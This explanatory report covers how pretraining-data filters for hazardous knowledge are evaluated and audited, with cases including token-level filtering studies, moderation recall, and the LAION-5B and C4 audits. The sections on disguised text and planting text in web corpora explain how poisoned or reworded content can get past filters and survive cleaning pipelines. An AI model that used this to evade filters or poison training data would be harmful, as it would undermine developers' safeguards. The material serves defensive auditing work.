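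Splitting a document into chunks can cut a laboratory protocol in half, and each half may look less hazardous than the whole. Overlapping the chunks avoids this, but an overlap of half a chunk roughly doubles the computation.

### Hazardous sentences in harmless documents

A dangerous 100-token paragraph makes up about 1 per cent of an 8,192-token chunk, so a classifier trained on whole hazardous papers may well score the chunk as harmless.

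A model can learn from fragments of another language inside ordinary documents. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on English web pages, some of which contained a few words of French. Rathi and Radford give the example of an English sentence that ends with "Je ne suis pas un imbecile". The model could still produce some basic French when prompted with examples. Blevins and Zettlemoyer found the same kind of text in T5's corpus. Among 200 lines that their classifier marked as non-English, 22 mixed English with another language and four contained translations.

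The French example may overstate how much a model can learn from hazardous fragments, because the same common French words recur in thousands of fragments. A particular laboratory procedure might appear in only a handful, and a model may need far more repetition than that to learn it.

Rathi and Radford measured how common fragments are in a corpus of educational web pages, using medicine as the proxy domain. According to their token classifier, only about 23 per cent of documents had no medical tokens, and in 37 per cent more than a tenth of the tokens were medical. Their document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, and only about half of the tokens in those were medical.

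These figures put an upper bound on the share of medical text that the document filter could have caught. If all documents were the same length, the flagged ones would contain medical tokens equal to 9 per cent of the corpus (18 per cent × 50 per cent). At least 19 per cent of documents were more than a tenth medical but not flagged (37 − 18), and these would contain medical tokens equal to at least 1.9 per cent of the corpus. The filter's token-level recall would therefore be at most 83 per cent (9 / 10.9), and probably lower. The document classifier still had an F1 of 0.941, because passing a page that Claude Sonnet 4 labelled non-medical counts as correct even if a tenth of the page is about medicine.

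### Labelling and filtering single tokens

Rathi and Radford therefore built a filter that judges each token. People can label documents fairly easily, but labelling millions of tokens by hand isn't practical. They took the labels from a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 9B, an open-weight model from Google. Each of its roughly 16,000 features tends to respond to one kind of text. The labelling took four steps:

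1. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a short description of each feature, such as "references to health and medical information".
2. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each description was medical. After discarding features whose descriptions fitted poorly, the researchers had 600 medical features.
3. They labelled a token medical if at least two of these features responded to it unusually strongly, meaning at least four standard deviations above their average.
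4. They extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this until nothing changed.

Requiring two features guards against a single badly described feature. The last step is meant to mark whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", and not only the word "catheter". Running Gemma over an entire corpus would take too much compute, so these labels were used to train a smaller classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical.

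The method depends on features for the subject, and a small model may not have suitable ones for narrow weapons topics. As an alternative, Rathi and Radford had Claude Sonnet 4 label whole sentences or documents and gave every token the label of its sentence or document. Filters trained on these labels were only slightly less effective.

There are two ways to filter the tokens the classifier marks. In masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a special "hidden" marker, so the model never sees it.

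Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model can still learn from the masked words. If the filter masks only "warfarin" in "She was taking warfarin, so she avoided spinach", the model still learns that the drug's name makes "spinach" more likely. Removing the word prevents this but leaves a gap in the text.

### Comparing token and document filtering

To compare document filters with token filters, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds so that each removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens. They trained a 521-million-parameter model on each filtered corpus and measured its loss on medical papers, which they wanted to be high, and on biology papers, which they wanted to be low. For the same loss on medicine, the token-filtered models consistently had a lower loss on biology. A document filter also discards the harmless text in each medical page it removes, which a token filter can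 keep.

Loss on medical text somewhat favours token filtering, because masking acts directly on the model's training to predict medical tokens, so the researchers also tested 1.8-billion-parameter models with questions. Both kinds of filtering brought scores on two medical exams close to chance. The difference was clearer when the models answered common health questions in their own words and Claude Sonnet 4 graded the answers. Token filtering made the answers at least ten times less correct, while document filtering had a smaller effect. When asked how adults get botulism, the document-filtered model still mentioned contaminated food, though it named the wrong microbes, while the model trained with masking attributed it to "Bullying, peer pressure, and social media".

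The advantage of filtering tokens may be smaller for weapons than for medicine. Medicine is a large part of an educational corpus, so keeping the harmless half of every medical page saves a lot of text. The "extra weak" filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed less than 1 per cent of pretraining documents. Even if half of that text was harmless, recovering it would add less than half a per cent to the corpus. For a rare subject, the stronger reason to filter tokens is to catch fragments in pages that a document filter would keep, which requires running the token classifier on the whole corpus.

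A token filter can also be too narrow. In a milder version of their Persian experiment, Oji and colleagues deleted only sentences that contained both parts of a fact. For Einstein's field of work, that meant any sentence with one of two spellings of his name and one of five Persian terms for physics. This removed 0.61 per cent of the Persian tokens but did not eliminate the signal about the facts. Other sentences about Einstein presumably revealed his field. A filter that removed only the sentences stating a dangerous fact might likewise leave enough surrounding text for a model to infer it.

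### Reporting recall by language, format and token

An auditor should report recall separately for each language and format, because a pooled figure mostly reflects whatever the test set contains most of. Suppose a test set has 10,000 hazardous documents, 300 of them in Russian:

| | Hazardous documents | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 9,700 | 9,680 | 99.8% |
| Russian | 300 | 120 | 40% |
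| Pooled | 10,000 | 9,800 | 98% |

The pooled recall of 98 per cent is correct for this test set. If the corpus has 100,000 hazardous documents, 20,000 of them in Russian, about 2,000 would leak at the pooled rate. At the separate rates for each language, about 12,000 Russian and 165 English documents would leak, so the filter's recall on the corpus would be just under 88 per cent.

Measuring recall separately for each language and format requires enough test documents in every group. If an auditor tests 50 hazardous Russian documents and the filter flags 20, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 55 per cent, which is precise enough to show that the filter is failing in Russian. To show that recall is at least 95 per cent, an auditor needs to test 59 hazardous documents and the filter must flag all of them. Doing this for ten languages in five formats each would take 2,950 documents,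 about a tenth of the size of the test set in *Deep Ignorance*.

The cheapest way to get documents in other languages is to translate labelled English ones. The auditor can then calculate how often the filter makes the same decision on both versions, which *MrGuard* (2025) calls cross-lingual consistency. But the filter is also consistent when it wrongly keeps both versions, so the auditor needs to measure recall as well. Oji and colleagues wrote their Persian test sentences from scratch because machine translation introduces errors of grammar and meaning. Translated papers also can't show how people on a Russian forum discuss the same subject, so a good test set would include some documents originally written in each language.

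Measuring recall by token requires labellers to mark the hazardous passages in a document instead of giving the whole document one label. Experts who check a random sample of the retained corpus already have to find those passages to decide that a document is hazardous. Recording each leaked document's language, its format and the length of its hazardous passages would take them little extra work and would show the auditor where the leaks are concentrated.

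## Paraphrased and deliberately disguised text

A filter can also miss hazardous knowledge that has been reworded. A textbook author may retell a paper for students, a language model may rewrite it for a website, or someone may alter it to get it past a filter. A fixed test set can measure recall fairly well on the first two kinds of text, because they aren't written to evade filters. It will overestimate recall on deliberately disguised text, because someone trying to beat a filter will change the text again if the first version fails.

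### Ordinary rewording

A blocklist's recall depends on how many of its terms survive the rewording. Suppose a paper contains ten different blocklisted terms, and an author who retells it keeps each one with probability *s*. Under the two-term rule in *Deep Ignorance*, the blocklist escalates the new text if at least two terms survive, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰ − 10*s*(1 − *s*)⁹

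| Chance that the author keeps each term | Chance that the blocklist escalates the new text |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 20% | 62% |
| 10% | 26% |

A writer who avoids one piece of jargon tends to avoid the rest, so the choices of terms aren't independent. Still, a blocklist should work well on a review article for specialists and poorly on a popular account. Popular accounts often leave out the dangerous details, but they can include them.

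A classifier that reads whole passages can still recognise the subject from the remaining words. Greiner-Petter, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Plagiarism Detection Task at PAN 2025*, compared both approaches in a contest. The organisers copied paragraphs from one research paper into another after one of three language models had paraphrased them, and the competing programs had to find the copied paragraphs. These are the results for three of the programs:

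| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for shared sequences of words | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| Comparing words first, then running a fine-tuned classifier | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Comparing embeddings, which represent meaning | 0.82 | 0.58 |

The program in the middle row works like a two-stage filter. Its classifier could do little, and the organisers suspect this is because the word comparison had already discarded most of the copied text.

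The problem is probably smaller for a blocklist than these figures suggest. Paraphrasing breaks up a sequence of words more easily than it removes a single technical name, and some prompts specified as little overlap with the original as possible. The contest also required programs to match each paragraph to its source, whereas a filter only has to recognise the subject.

The meaning-based programs did badly on texts from the 2012 contest. Recall fell from 0.82 to 0.45 for the embedding method and from 0.57 to 0.03 for one team's program, while it rose from 0.08 to 0.35 for the word-sequence method. The embedding method's recall fell partly because it compared whole paragraphs, which didn't suit the older texts. The teams had also set their thresholds on the newer data. A pretraining classifier tuned on papers and a few kinds of rewrite could fail in the same way on text reworded in other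 ways.

### Text rewritten by language models

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive from which many pretraining corpora come. After correcting for the errors of their detection software, they estimated that about 24 per cent of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025 and was lower on university and government sites than on commercial ones. The researchers didn't measure how many of these pages retell scientific papers.

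A model that rewrites a paper for a general audience may drop its technical terms, as a human author would. A summary is also less likely to contain two blocklisted terms because it is shorter. A classifier may instead fail because it has learned the style of its training documents along with their subject.

The closest measurements come from tests of software that tries to recognise AI-written text. *ARB* (2026) cites a test by Mady and colleagues in which fine-tuned classifiers scored almost perfectly on ChatGPT's answers but lost about 12 to 13 points of balanced accuracy (the average of recall on the two classes) after the answers were translated, summarised or paraphrased. A topic filter should lose less, because rewording can remove the signs of who wrote a text but usually doesn't change its subject.

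Even a moderate drop in recall on model-written text would matter, given how much of the web models now write. Suppose a filter has 95 per cent recall on hazardous pages written by people and 83 per cent on those written by models, and models wrote 24 per cent of the hazardous pages. Its overall recall is then 0.76 × 95 + 0.24 × 83, or about 92 per cent, and it lets through 58 per cent more hazardous pages than it would with 95 per cent recall on all of them. Recall measured on an older crawl would also go out of date as the share of model-written pages grows.

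A model can still learn from a leaked document that has been reworded. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation, includes some trained on biographies and exam questions that GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased. An attacker who knew all but one detail of a biography could recover the missing detail from these models with 89 per cent accuracy, somewhat less than from models trained on the original text. But models trained on paraphrased exam questions scored no better than chance on the originals. Paraphrasing may therefore interfere less with learning facts about a subject than with learning to answer a particular question.

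### Text written to avoid detection

Researchers have tested disguised text mostly on moderation software, which screens posts and chatbot prompts. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. They compared explicit hate speech with implicit hate speech, which conveys the same hostility through stereotypes, irony or coded language, without slurs. Recall was usually much lower on the implicit kind:

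| Service | Explicit comments | Implicit, partly machine-written | Implicit, real posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 91.9% | 48.1% | 74.9% |
| Google | 98.2% | 64.5% | 77.6% |
| Microsoft | 71.9% | 36.1% | 58.0% |
| OpenAI | 74.4% | 66.8% | 46.6% |
| Perspective | 79.1% | 24.6% | 45.0% |

Google's high recall on explicit comments came with a false-positive rate of 58 per cent. The three columns use different collections of text, so differences other than the disguise may explain some of the gap. All five services presumably use trained classifiers, and Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate speech. A classifier that relies on a few words has some of a blocklist's weaknesses.

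On the partly machine-written set, Perspective flagged only 1.2 per cent of harmless text, and its scores ranked a hateful text above a harmless one about 83 per cent of the time. A lower threshold would therefore have recovered some of the lost recall, but also produced more false positives. A blocklist offers much less room for adjustment, because a document with none of its terms scores zero whatever the threshold.

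Writers can also disguise text by altering its characters. *SinoGlyphBench* (2026) tested 12 language models as moderators on Chinese text with altered character shapes. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average, and the models missed more harmful items and flagged more harmless ones. *LionGuard 2* (2025) added random typing errors to texts in Singlish, the English spoken in Singapore. The F1 score of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2, while the paper's own classifier fell only from 87.1 to 85.6. The previous version of that classifier improved from 58.4 to 64.2, so the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the classifier. Random errors are a mild test, since nobody chose them to fool the software.

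A person who can test text against the filter will find its weaknesses sooner. If a filter has recall *r* on some kind of disguised text and each version is an independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *k* versions gets through is 1 − *r*ᵏ. With 95 per cent recall and 20 versions, that is 64 per cent. Attempts by one person aren't independent, but someone who learns from each failure could have a higher chance of success.

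### Planting disguised text in a web corpus

Someone who has a hazardous document and wants an open-weight model's help with it has little reason to plant it on the web for a developer to collect, because they can put it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied that way. Planting makes more sense for someone who wants other people's models to have the knowledge, or who wants to discredit a developer's claims about its filter. Disguised text in pretraining data probably comes more often from people who disguised it for other reasons, such as getting past a forum's moderators, before crawlers collected it.

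Planting text in a pretraining dataset is feasible, though. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that an attacker could do it by buying expired web addresses that the dataset still listed, or by editing Wikipedia at the right time. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, noted that anyone can also put any amount of text on their own website, and that pretraining datasets are too large to verify fully.

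These attacks depended on a few known sources, or left open whether the planted text would survive the developer's cleaning. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated survival for comments on ordinary web pages. They sampled 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, replaced existing comments with their own text in offline copies, and ran the copies through the cleaning steps used for Dolma 3, an open pretraining corpus:

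| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page carries comments | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes the rule-based, language and quality filters | 5.5% |
| All three | 0.13% |

An attacker would have to try about 750 randomly chosen pages, most of them without comments, for each one that reached the corpus. But software can post comments automatically, and 0.13 per cent of the documents in Common Crawl is about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. When a language model rewrote the corpus text, a step some developers now use, about two-thirds of the planted claims survived, but strings that didn't read like natural writing were lost. Crude disguises may therefore fail at this step even if they pass the filter.

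Dolma 3's cleaning steps include no filter for hazardous subjects. If a developer added one with recall *r* on the disguised text, the share that got through would be 0.13 per cent × (1 − *r*). The attacker would need about 1,500 attempts per document at 50 per cent recall and about 7,500 at 90 per cent. The second figure is about ten times the number needed without the filter, an increase that matters less to an attacker running software than to one typing by hand.

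Graf and colleagues used comments averaging 37.5 words, far too short for a laboratory protocol. Their attackers wanted to change a model's opinions or damage it, not teach it a skill. The researchers tested only one pipeline and didn't post on live websites, where protection against automated comments would probably lower the success rate.

Publishing a filter also makes it easier to plant text that gets past it. Graf and colleagues assume that the attacker can run publicly released filtering tools, and O'Brien and colleagues have released their filtering code. Outside auditors need the same access, so a developer has to weigh the value of audits against the risk of helping attackers.

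### Training the filter on rewritten text

A developer can respond to paraphrased and disguised text by rewriting hazardous documents and adding the results to the filter's training set. This approach works in at least one setting, the detection of human-AI co-authorship. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) found that detectors trained only on ordinary text did much worse on paraphrased text. Detectors trained on text paraphrased once held up on text paraphrased once or twice, and adding twice-paraphrased text to the training set helped little. But the test paraphrases were of the same kind as those used in training.

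Llama 3.1 8B wrote 45,801 (68 per cent) of the 67,517 hazardous documents used to train the classifier in *Deep Ignorance*, by rewriting papers as lectures, exams and articles. The rewrites in the test set come from the same model and prompts but from different papers. Testing on them therefore shows whether a classifier generalises to new papers, but not whether it generalises to a lecture by a professor or an article by another model.

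The training set could also teach a classifier to treat signs of Llama's writing as evidence of hazard. O'Brien and colleagues had Llama rewrite harmless biology papers too, but fewer of them, so 71 per cent of the rewrites in the training set are labelled hazardous, compared with 16 per cent of the other documents. The test set has a weaker version of the same pattern (58 and 20 per cent), so relying on those signs would also raise the classifier's test score. Nobody has shown that the classifier learned this, but if it did, it would do worse on text written by people than on the test's rewrites.

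It is uncertain how much a filter's recall depends on which model wrote the text. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial service that screens messages for fraud, bullying and similar harms, using test messages written by three language models. The service caught 93.6 per cent of the harmful messages by Claude, 89.5 per cent of those by Gemini and 67.9 per cent of those by Qwen, the model held back as a check. The Qwen figure is based on 19 of 28 messages, so the true recall could be anywhere from 49 to 82 per cent. All the Qwen messages were also in English, where recall was lower than in Ukrainian.

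*BELLS-O* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Of 24 moderation systems, 20 were better at detecting harmful prompts that a language model had generated and paraphrased than hand-written or externally sourced ones. The median difference was only 2.8 percentage points, and each system's gap was uncertain by 3 to 6 points.

A developer could measure this kind of gap by, for example, training the classifier on lectures and articles and testing it on exams, or training it on one model's rewrites and testing it on another's. If recall barely dropped, the classifier would probably work on other rewrites too. But retraining the classifier can't help with documents that the blocklist doesn't escalate to it. To catch those, the developer would have to add terms from plainer rewrites to the blocklist, which would escalate more harmless pages, or run the classifier on the whole corpus.

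### Testing with text that outsiders wrote

A better test uses text by people who didn't build the filter and haven't seen its blocklist, its training documents or the prompts used to produce those documents. Subject experts could provide ordinary rewording by retelling the same papers for students, colleagues and general readers. The auditor could produce machine rewrites with several models that weren't used to build the filter. A separate group would write the disguised text and could submit it to the filter repeatedly.

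Hartmann and colleagues show that outsiders can run such an audit without seeing a classifier's inner workings, since they only submitted text and recorded the results. They repeated two of their three experiments a few months later and got consistent results, which is a useful check because a service's owner may change it. An auditor of a pretraining filter would need similar access from the developer, and the threshold the developer used on the real corpus.

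Writing the test is difficult. Tuzhykov, who didn't build the service he tested, had planned to use messages written by people but used the Qwen messages instead for lack of time. *LionGuard 2* used 391 difficult cases that native speakers were paid to write, although it was testing its own classifier. Test texts about biological weapons could themselves be dangerous, so the writers would do better to start from papers like those in WMDP's collection, which cover related knowledge that is harmless in itself.

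As with languages and formats, the auditor should report recall separately for ordinary rewording, machine rewriting and deliberate disguise, and for each writer or model. For disguised text, the auditor should also report how many attempts the writers needed to get a text past the filter.

The auditor should also run the originals through the filter to see what the rewording changed. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (2025) compares a moderation classifier's average output on original texts with its average on paraphrased ones, but averages can hide errors that cancel out. Suppose a filter flags 900 of 1,000 hazardous documents and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones, and after paraphrasing it flags 820 and 100. It flags 920 documents both times, so the average is the same, although recall has fallen from 90 to 82 per cent.

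The set therefore also needs harmless texts that resemble the hazardous ones. Tuzhykov included 171 messages that kept most of the wording of a harmful message but removed everything harmful. The service flagged 5.8 per cent of these and none of the 99 unrelated everyday messages. In a filter audit, the same writers could rewrite ordinary biology papers in the same formats. A filter that had only learned to recognise a style would then flag these texts as well.

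## Independent audits that found prohibited content in filtered datasets

Independent auditors have searched filtered datasets for illegal images, obscenity and hate speech far more often than for weapons knowledge. Their audits still show how prohibited content gets past a filter, how outsiders can find it, and that a count of it is a poor measure of the filter's recall.

### Illegal images in LAION-5B

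In 2022 LAION, a German non-profit, assembled LAION-5B, a list of about 5.85 billion links to pictures on the web, taken from Common Crawl. Each link comes with the picture's caption and a few scores. Developers of image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, used the list to download pictures for training.

LAION tried to remove child sexual abuse images before releasing the list. David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, described the filter in Hendrix's interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (2023). An image model compared each picture with keywords for unwanted content. Thiel thought some of the keywords were poor choices, such as "underaged", a legal category that an image model hasn't learned to recognize. LAION also scored how likely each picture was to be sexual or otherwise "unsafe", but it left high-scoring pictures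 in the dataset for users to deal with. In 2021 a LAION lead engineer wrote in a public chat that there was no guarantee the filter had caught everything, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023).

The audit began with a tip. Alex Champandard, an AI researcher, had found a link in LAION-5B with a Spanish caption that seemed to describe child abuse. He also noticed that somebody had reported a similar entry in August 2022 to Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, and had waited seven months for a reply. After he raised the matter publicly, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for such images and had found none. Thiel's first check, on a sample from the outside party who contacted him, also found none.

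Thiel then set out to search systematically, and reported the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023). CSAM stands for child sexual abuse material. US law bars most institutions from viewing it, so the researchers had to search without looking at the pictures. The method had six steps:

1. They selected the links most likely to be illegal, using LAION's own "unsafe" score and keywords in the captions.
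2. They submitted these links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that fetches a picture, computes a fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. PhotoDNA uses a perceptual hash, which is designed to survive small changes such as resizing.
3. They sent the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images and could rule out false matches.
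4. For each confirmed image, they searched the dataset for its nearest neighbours, the pictures with the most similar embeddings, and sent those to PhotoDNA too.
5. They ran some pictures that PhotoDNA didn't recognise through a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, to look for abuse images that weren't yet on any list. The Canadian centre checked the highest-scoring ones.
6. They compared exact hashes stored in the dataset with a database from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the US. An exact hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, so this catches only identical copies.

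Narrowing the search was necessary because PhotoDNA accepted about five links a second by default, and checking all 5.85 billion at that rate would have taken 37 years.

MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* reports that, in one segment of the dataset, the first pass found 27 matches and a nearest-neighbour search expanded these to 2,773 candidates. Of the 1,954 candidates still online, PhotoDNA matched 88, or about 1 in 22, compared with about 1 in 5.8 million for confirmed images in the whole dataset. The 88 matches came from 43 different images, which appeared up to eight times each.

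In total, the researchers found 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them.

### Why the count is a lower bound

Thiel's report calls its figure "inherently a significant undercount" (quoted by 404 Media) because lists of known images are incomplete, many links had gone dead, the researchers didn't have the original pictures, and the "unsafe" score that guided the search makes mistakes.

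About 30 per cent of the links that the researchers checked no longer worked, and Thiel expected abuse images to disappear faster than other pictures because hosts take them down. Someone who downloaded the dataset in 2022 could therefore have trained on images that no auditor could see in 2023. Thiel told Hendrix his gut feeling was that the true number of abuse images was two to five times what he had found.

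The first step also limited what the search could find. Most of the images that Thiel found had an "unsafe" probability above 90 per cent, but he had started by looking at high-scoring images. That doesn't fully explain the figure, because the exact-hash comparison didn't depend on the score and the nearest-neighbour search used it only to choose starting points. But the search would have missed an abuse image with a low score, no suspicious caption, no close neighbour among the confirmed images and no entry on a hash list.

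The count therefore doesn't show how good LAION's filter was. Calculating the filter's recall also requires the number of illegal images it removed before release, which the audit didn't estimate. The table shows recall for three invented values of that number. The first column assumes that only the 1,008 confirmed images got through, and the second assumes that about 5,000 did, the top of Thiel's range.

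| Illegal images removed before release | Recall if 1,008 got through | Recall if 5,040 got through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 91% | 66% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 95% |

An excellent filter or a very poor one could have produced this audit result. To tell them apart, LAION or an auditor would have had to run the hash lists over the unfiltered links and count how many known images the filter caught.

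### The cleaned release

LAION withdrew LAION-5B and the smaller LAION-400M on 19 December 2023, citing "an abundance of caution" in a statement that Fortune (2023) quoted. It later complained that it had heard about the findings from a Bloomberg journalist one day before publication, although the researchers had known for weeks or months. In computer security, people who find a flaw usually tell whoever can fix it before making it public.

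Thiel pointed out that if LAION simply deleted a few thousand links and published the cleaned dataset, anyone with an old copy could compare the two versions and obtain a list of links to abuse images.

When LAION released Re-LAION-5B in August 2024, it explained how it had found illegal images in the original dataset without opening any links (LAION, 2024). It obtained 2.2 million hashes from the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, 14 million from the Canadian centre, and a list from Thiel. It compared these with hashes of every picture in the dataset. LAION had computed those in 2023 as a precaution against poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues showed that attackers could swap the pictures behind old links.

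LAION removed 2,236 links that matched. It also removed about 65 million others, 1.1 per cent of the dataset, which had an "unsafe" score above 0.95 and suspicious words in the caption. These extra removals hide the illegal links, which make up about 1 in 29,000 of the links removed. A stricter version of the dataset drops all pictures that score above 0.45, about 176 million in all.

LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound on the number of links to possible abuse images, and says this disproves claims of many thousands. It is an upper bound only for images that LAION's partners already knew about, and many of the links were probably dead. According to LAION, the Canadian centre's list matched 1,129 links, the British charity's 18 and Thiel's 1,714, with some overlap. The two charities' lists, which held 16.2 million hashes in total, therefore matched at most 1,147 links between them. At least 1,089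 links, almost half of those LAION removed, matched only Thiel's list.

This is partly because LAION could compare only exact hashes, while Thiel's search also recognised altered copies. His list may also have included suspected but unconfirmed images.

Between 607 and 625 links must have matched both the Canadian list and Thiel's, which gives a rough capture-recapture estimate of about 3,100 to 3,200 such links in the dataset. The estimate assumes the two lists were independent, but the Canadian centre had checked many of Thiel's matches, which would make it too low. Any links that Thiel wrongly suspected would make it too high. Neither list could include images unlike any already reported.

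LAION also wrote that it chose a threshold of 0.95 because that was the lowest "unsafe" score among the matches. But its clean-up log records 92 images from Thiel that scored below 0.95, which LAION removed by their hashes. Unlisted images with equally low scores would have stayed in the less strict version of the dataset.

The cleaned dataset did not change models that developers had already trained. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that an older version of Stable Diffusion remained easily available until Runway ML removed it the week of the cleaned dataset's release. Thiel's report had named that version as the most popular model for making explicit images. Thiel had also estimated that probably thousands of models were derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5.

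In 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection reported child abuse images in another dataset, NudeNet, which is used to train software that detects nudity. More than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset or a classifier trained on it. The centre reviewed 50 of them and found that 13 had used the dataset and 29 had used the classifier. People who build filters collect examples of what they want to remove, so their training sets need auditing too.

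### What a word list did to C4

Google researchers made C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, from an April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and trained the language model T5 on it. They dropped lines that didn't end in punctuation and very short pages, and kept only pages that software identified as English with at least 99 per cent confidence. They also removed every page containing any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", which was originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting rude words.

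The Google researchers published their scripts but not the finished corpus, and running the scripts cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 and released three versions of it:

| Version | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| English pages, no other filters | 1.1 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
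| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The difference between the last two rows is the text the word list removed, which is 7.6 per cent of the documents but 21 per cent of the tokens. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the retained ones about 430. Because a single listed word is enough to remove a document, the rule removes long documents more often, and a developer who reported only the share of documents removed would greatly understate how much text was lost.

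Dodge and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of the documents the list had removed and used software to sort them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, containing 31 per cent of the documents, were mostly sexual. The others included groups about science, medicine, law and politics. The list's precision may differ from 31 per cent, because its makers also meant to catch hateful and abusive language, and because the documents in a group may not all share its main subject. But a large share of the removed text was clearly harmless.

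The word list removed some dialects and topics more often than others. Dodge and colleagues used a model trained on geolocated tweets to guess the dialect of each page. The list removed 42 per cent of pages that the model classed as African American English and 32 per cent of those classed as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 per cent of those classed as White-aligned. It was also more likely to remove mentions of sexual orientation than mentions of race or ethnicity. The researchers read a sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22 and 36 per cent respectively to be neither offensive nor sexual.

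A hazard filter could also remove a disproportionate share of the text about certain subjects. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* includes the name of a mosquito species, and a list like that could remove much of a corpus's text about tropical diseases. The average false-positive rate would not show this loss, just as it does not show the loss of one dialect in C4.

C4 also contained text that nobody had planned to include. The website with the most tokens was Google's patent search. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require filings in a language other than English, so much of that text was machine-translated, some of it from scanned paper. US military websites contributed about 34 million tokens. The researchers found this by counting tokens by web address, without having to judge what the text says. Such a count could be a good start for a developer filtering out weapons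 knowledge, because technical patents and military documents may plausibly contain it.

Dodge and colleagues also found questions from standard tests of language models. Searching for exact matches, ignoring capitalization and punctuation, they found between 2 and 25 per cent of the target texts from several test sets, and 54 per cent of the sentences from one set built from Wikipedia. These are lower bounds, since lightly edited copies wouldn't match. They also describe how OpenAI's researchers discovered only after training GPT-3 that a bug had kept their filter from removing some test questions. Retraining would have cost too much, so OpenAI's researchers estimated the effect on GPT-3's test scores instead.

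Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists for web text, partly because hateful and lewd writing often contains no listed word. But their evidence about the list mainly concerns its precision. They examined what it had removed and didn't estimate how much offensive text it had missed. Others could use their release to make that estimate by labeling a sample from the version made without the word list and counting how many of the offensive pages the list catches.

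*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), by Stranisci and Hardmeier, applied the C4 list and six other filters to five samples of about 103,000 documents each from Common Crawl's August 2024 snapshot, taken five years after the one used for C4. The study looked only at sentences that mentioned identifiable people. The C4 list removed between 1.6 and 4.2 per cent of the mentions, depending on the people's gender and origin. This is lower than the 7.6 per cent in C4, but the figures aren't directly comparable because Stranisci and Hardmeier removed single sentences and the Google researchers removed whole pages.

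### Hateful captions in a larger dataset

LAION-400M, the smaller dataset, came out before LAION-5B. Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, asked whether hateful text became more common as LAION's datasets grew. They compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the roughly two billion English entries of LAION-5B, by drawing 3.2 million captions from the first and 12.8 million from the second. Pysentimiento, a freely available text classifier, scored each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. Their measure, the hate content rate, is the percentage of captions whose score exceeds a threshold *t*:

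hate content rate = 100 × (captions scoring above *t*) / (captions scored)

The rate of hateful captions was nearly 12 per cent higher in the larger dataset. Since that dataset also had about five times as many captions, it would have contained about 5.6 times as many hateful ones. Its rate was higher at every threshold.

Birhane and colleagues suggest two explanations. LAION may have drawn on lower-quality parts of Common Crawl to reach the larger size. It had also lowered the minimum score for how well a caption had to match its picture from 0.3 to 0.28, so a small change to a filter unrelated to hate may have affected how much hateful text got in.

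The rates are small, at most about 0.6 per cent for the hateful category in LAION-400M and 0.7 per cent in LAION-2B-en. If the classifier wrongly flagged even half a per cent of harmless captions, most of its flags would be false alarms. One of the captions it scored as very likely hateful is a political complaint about government spending on illegal immigrants, which not all readers would call hateful. If the classifier makes mistakes equally often on both datasets, comparing them cancels out some of this error, so the increase is better supported than either rate.

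The researchers also examined whether filtering by LAION's "unsafe" score, which is based only on the image, would remove the hateful captions. Some remained even with a strict cut-off. A text filter could similarly miss prohibited content if it checked the body of a page but not its comments or attached files.

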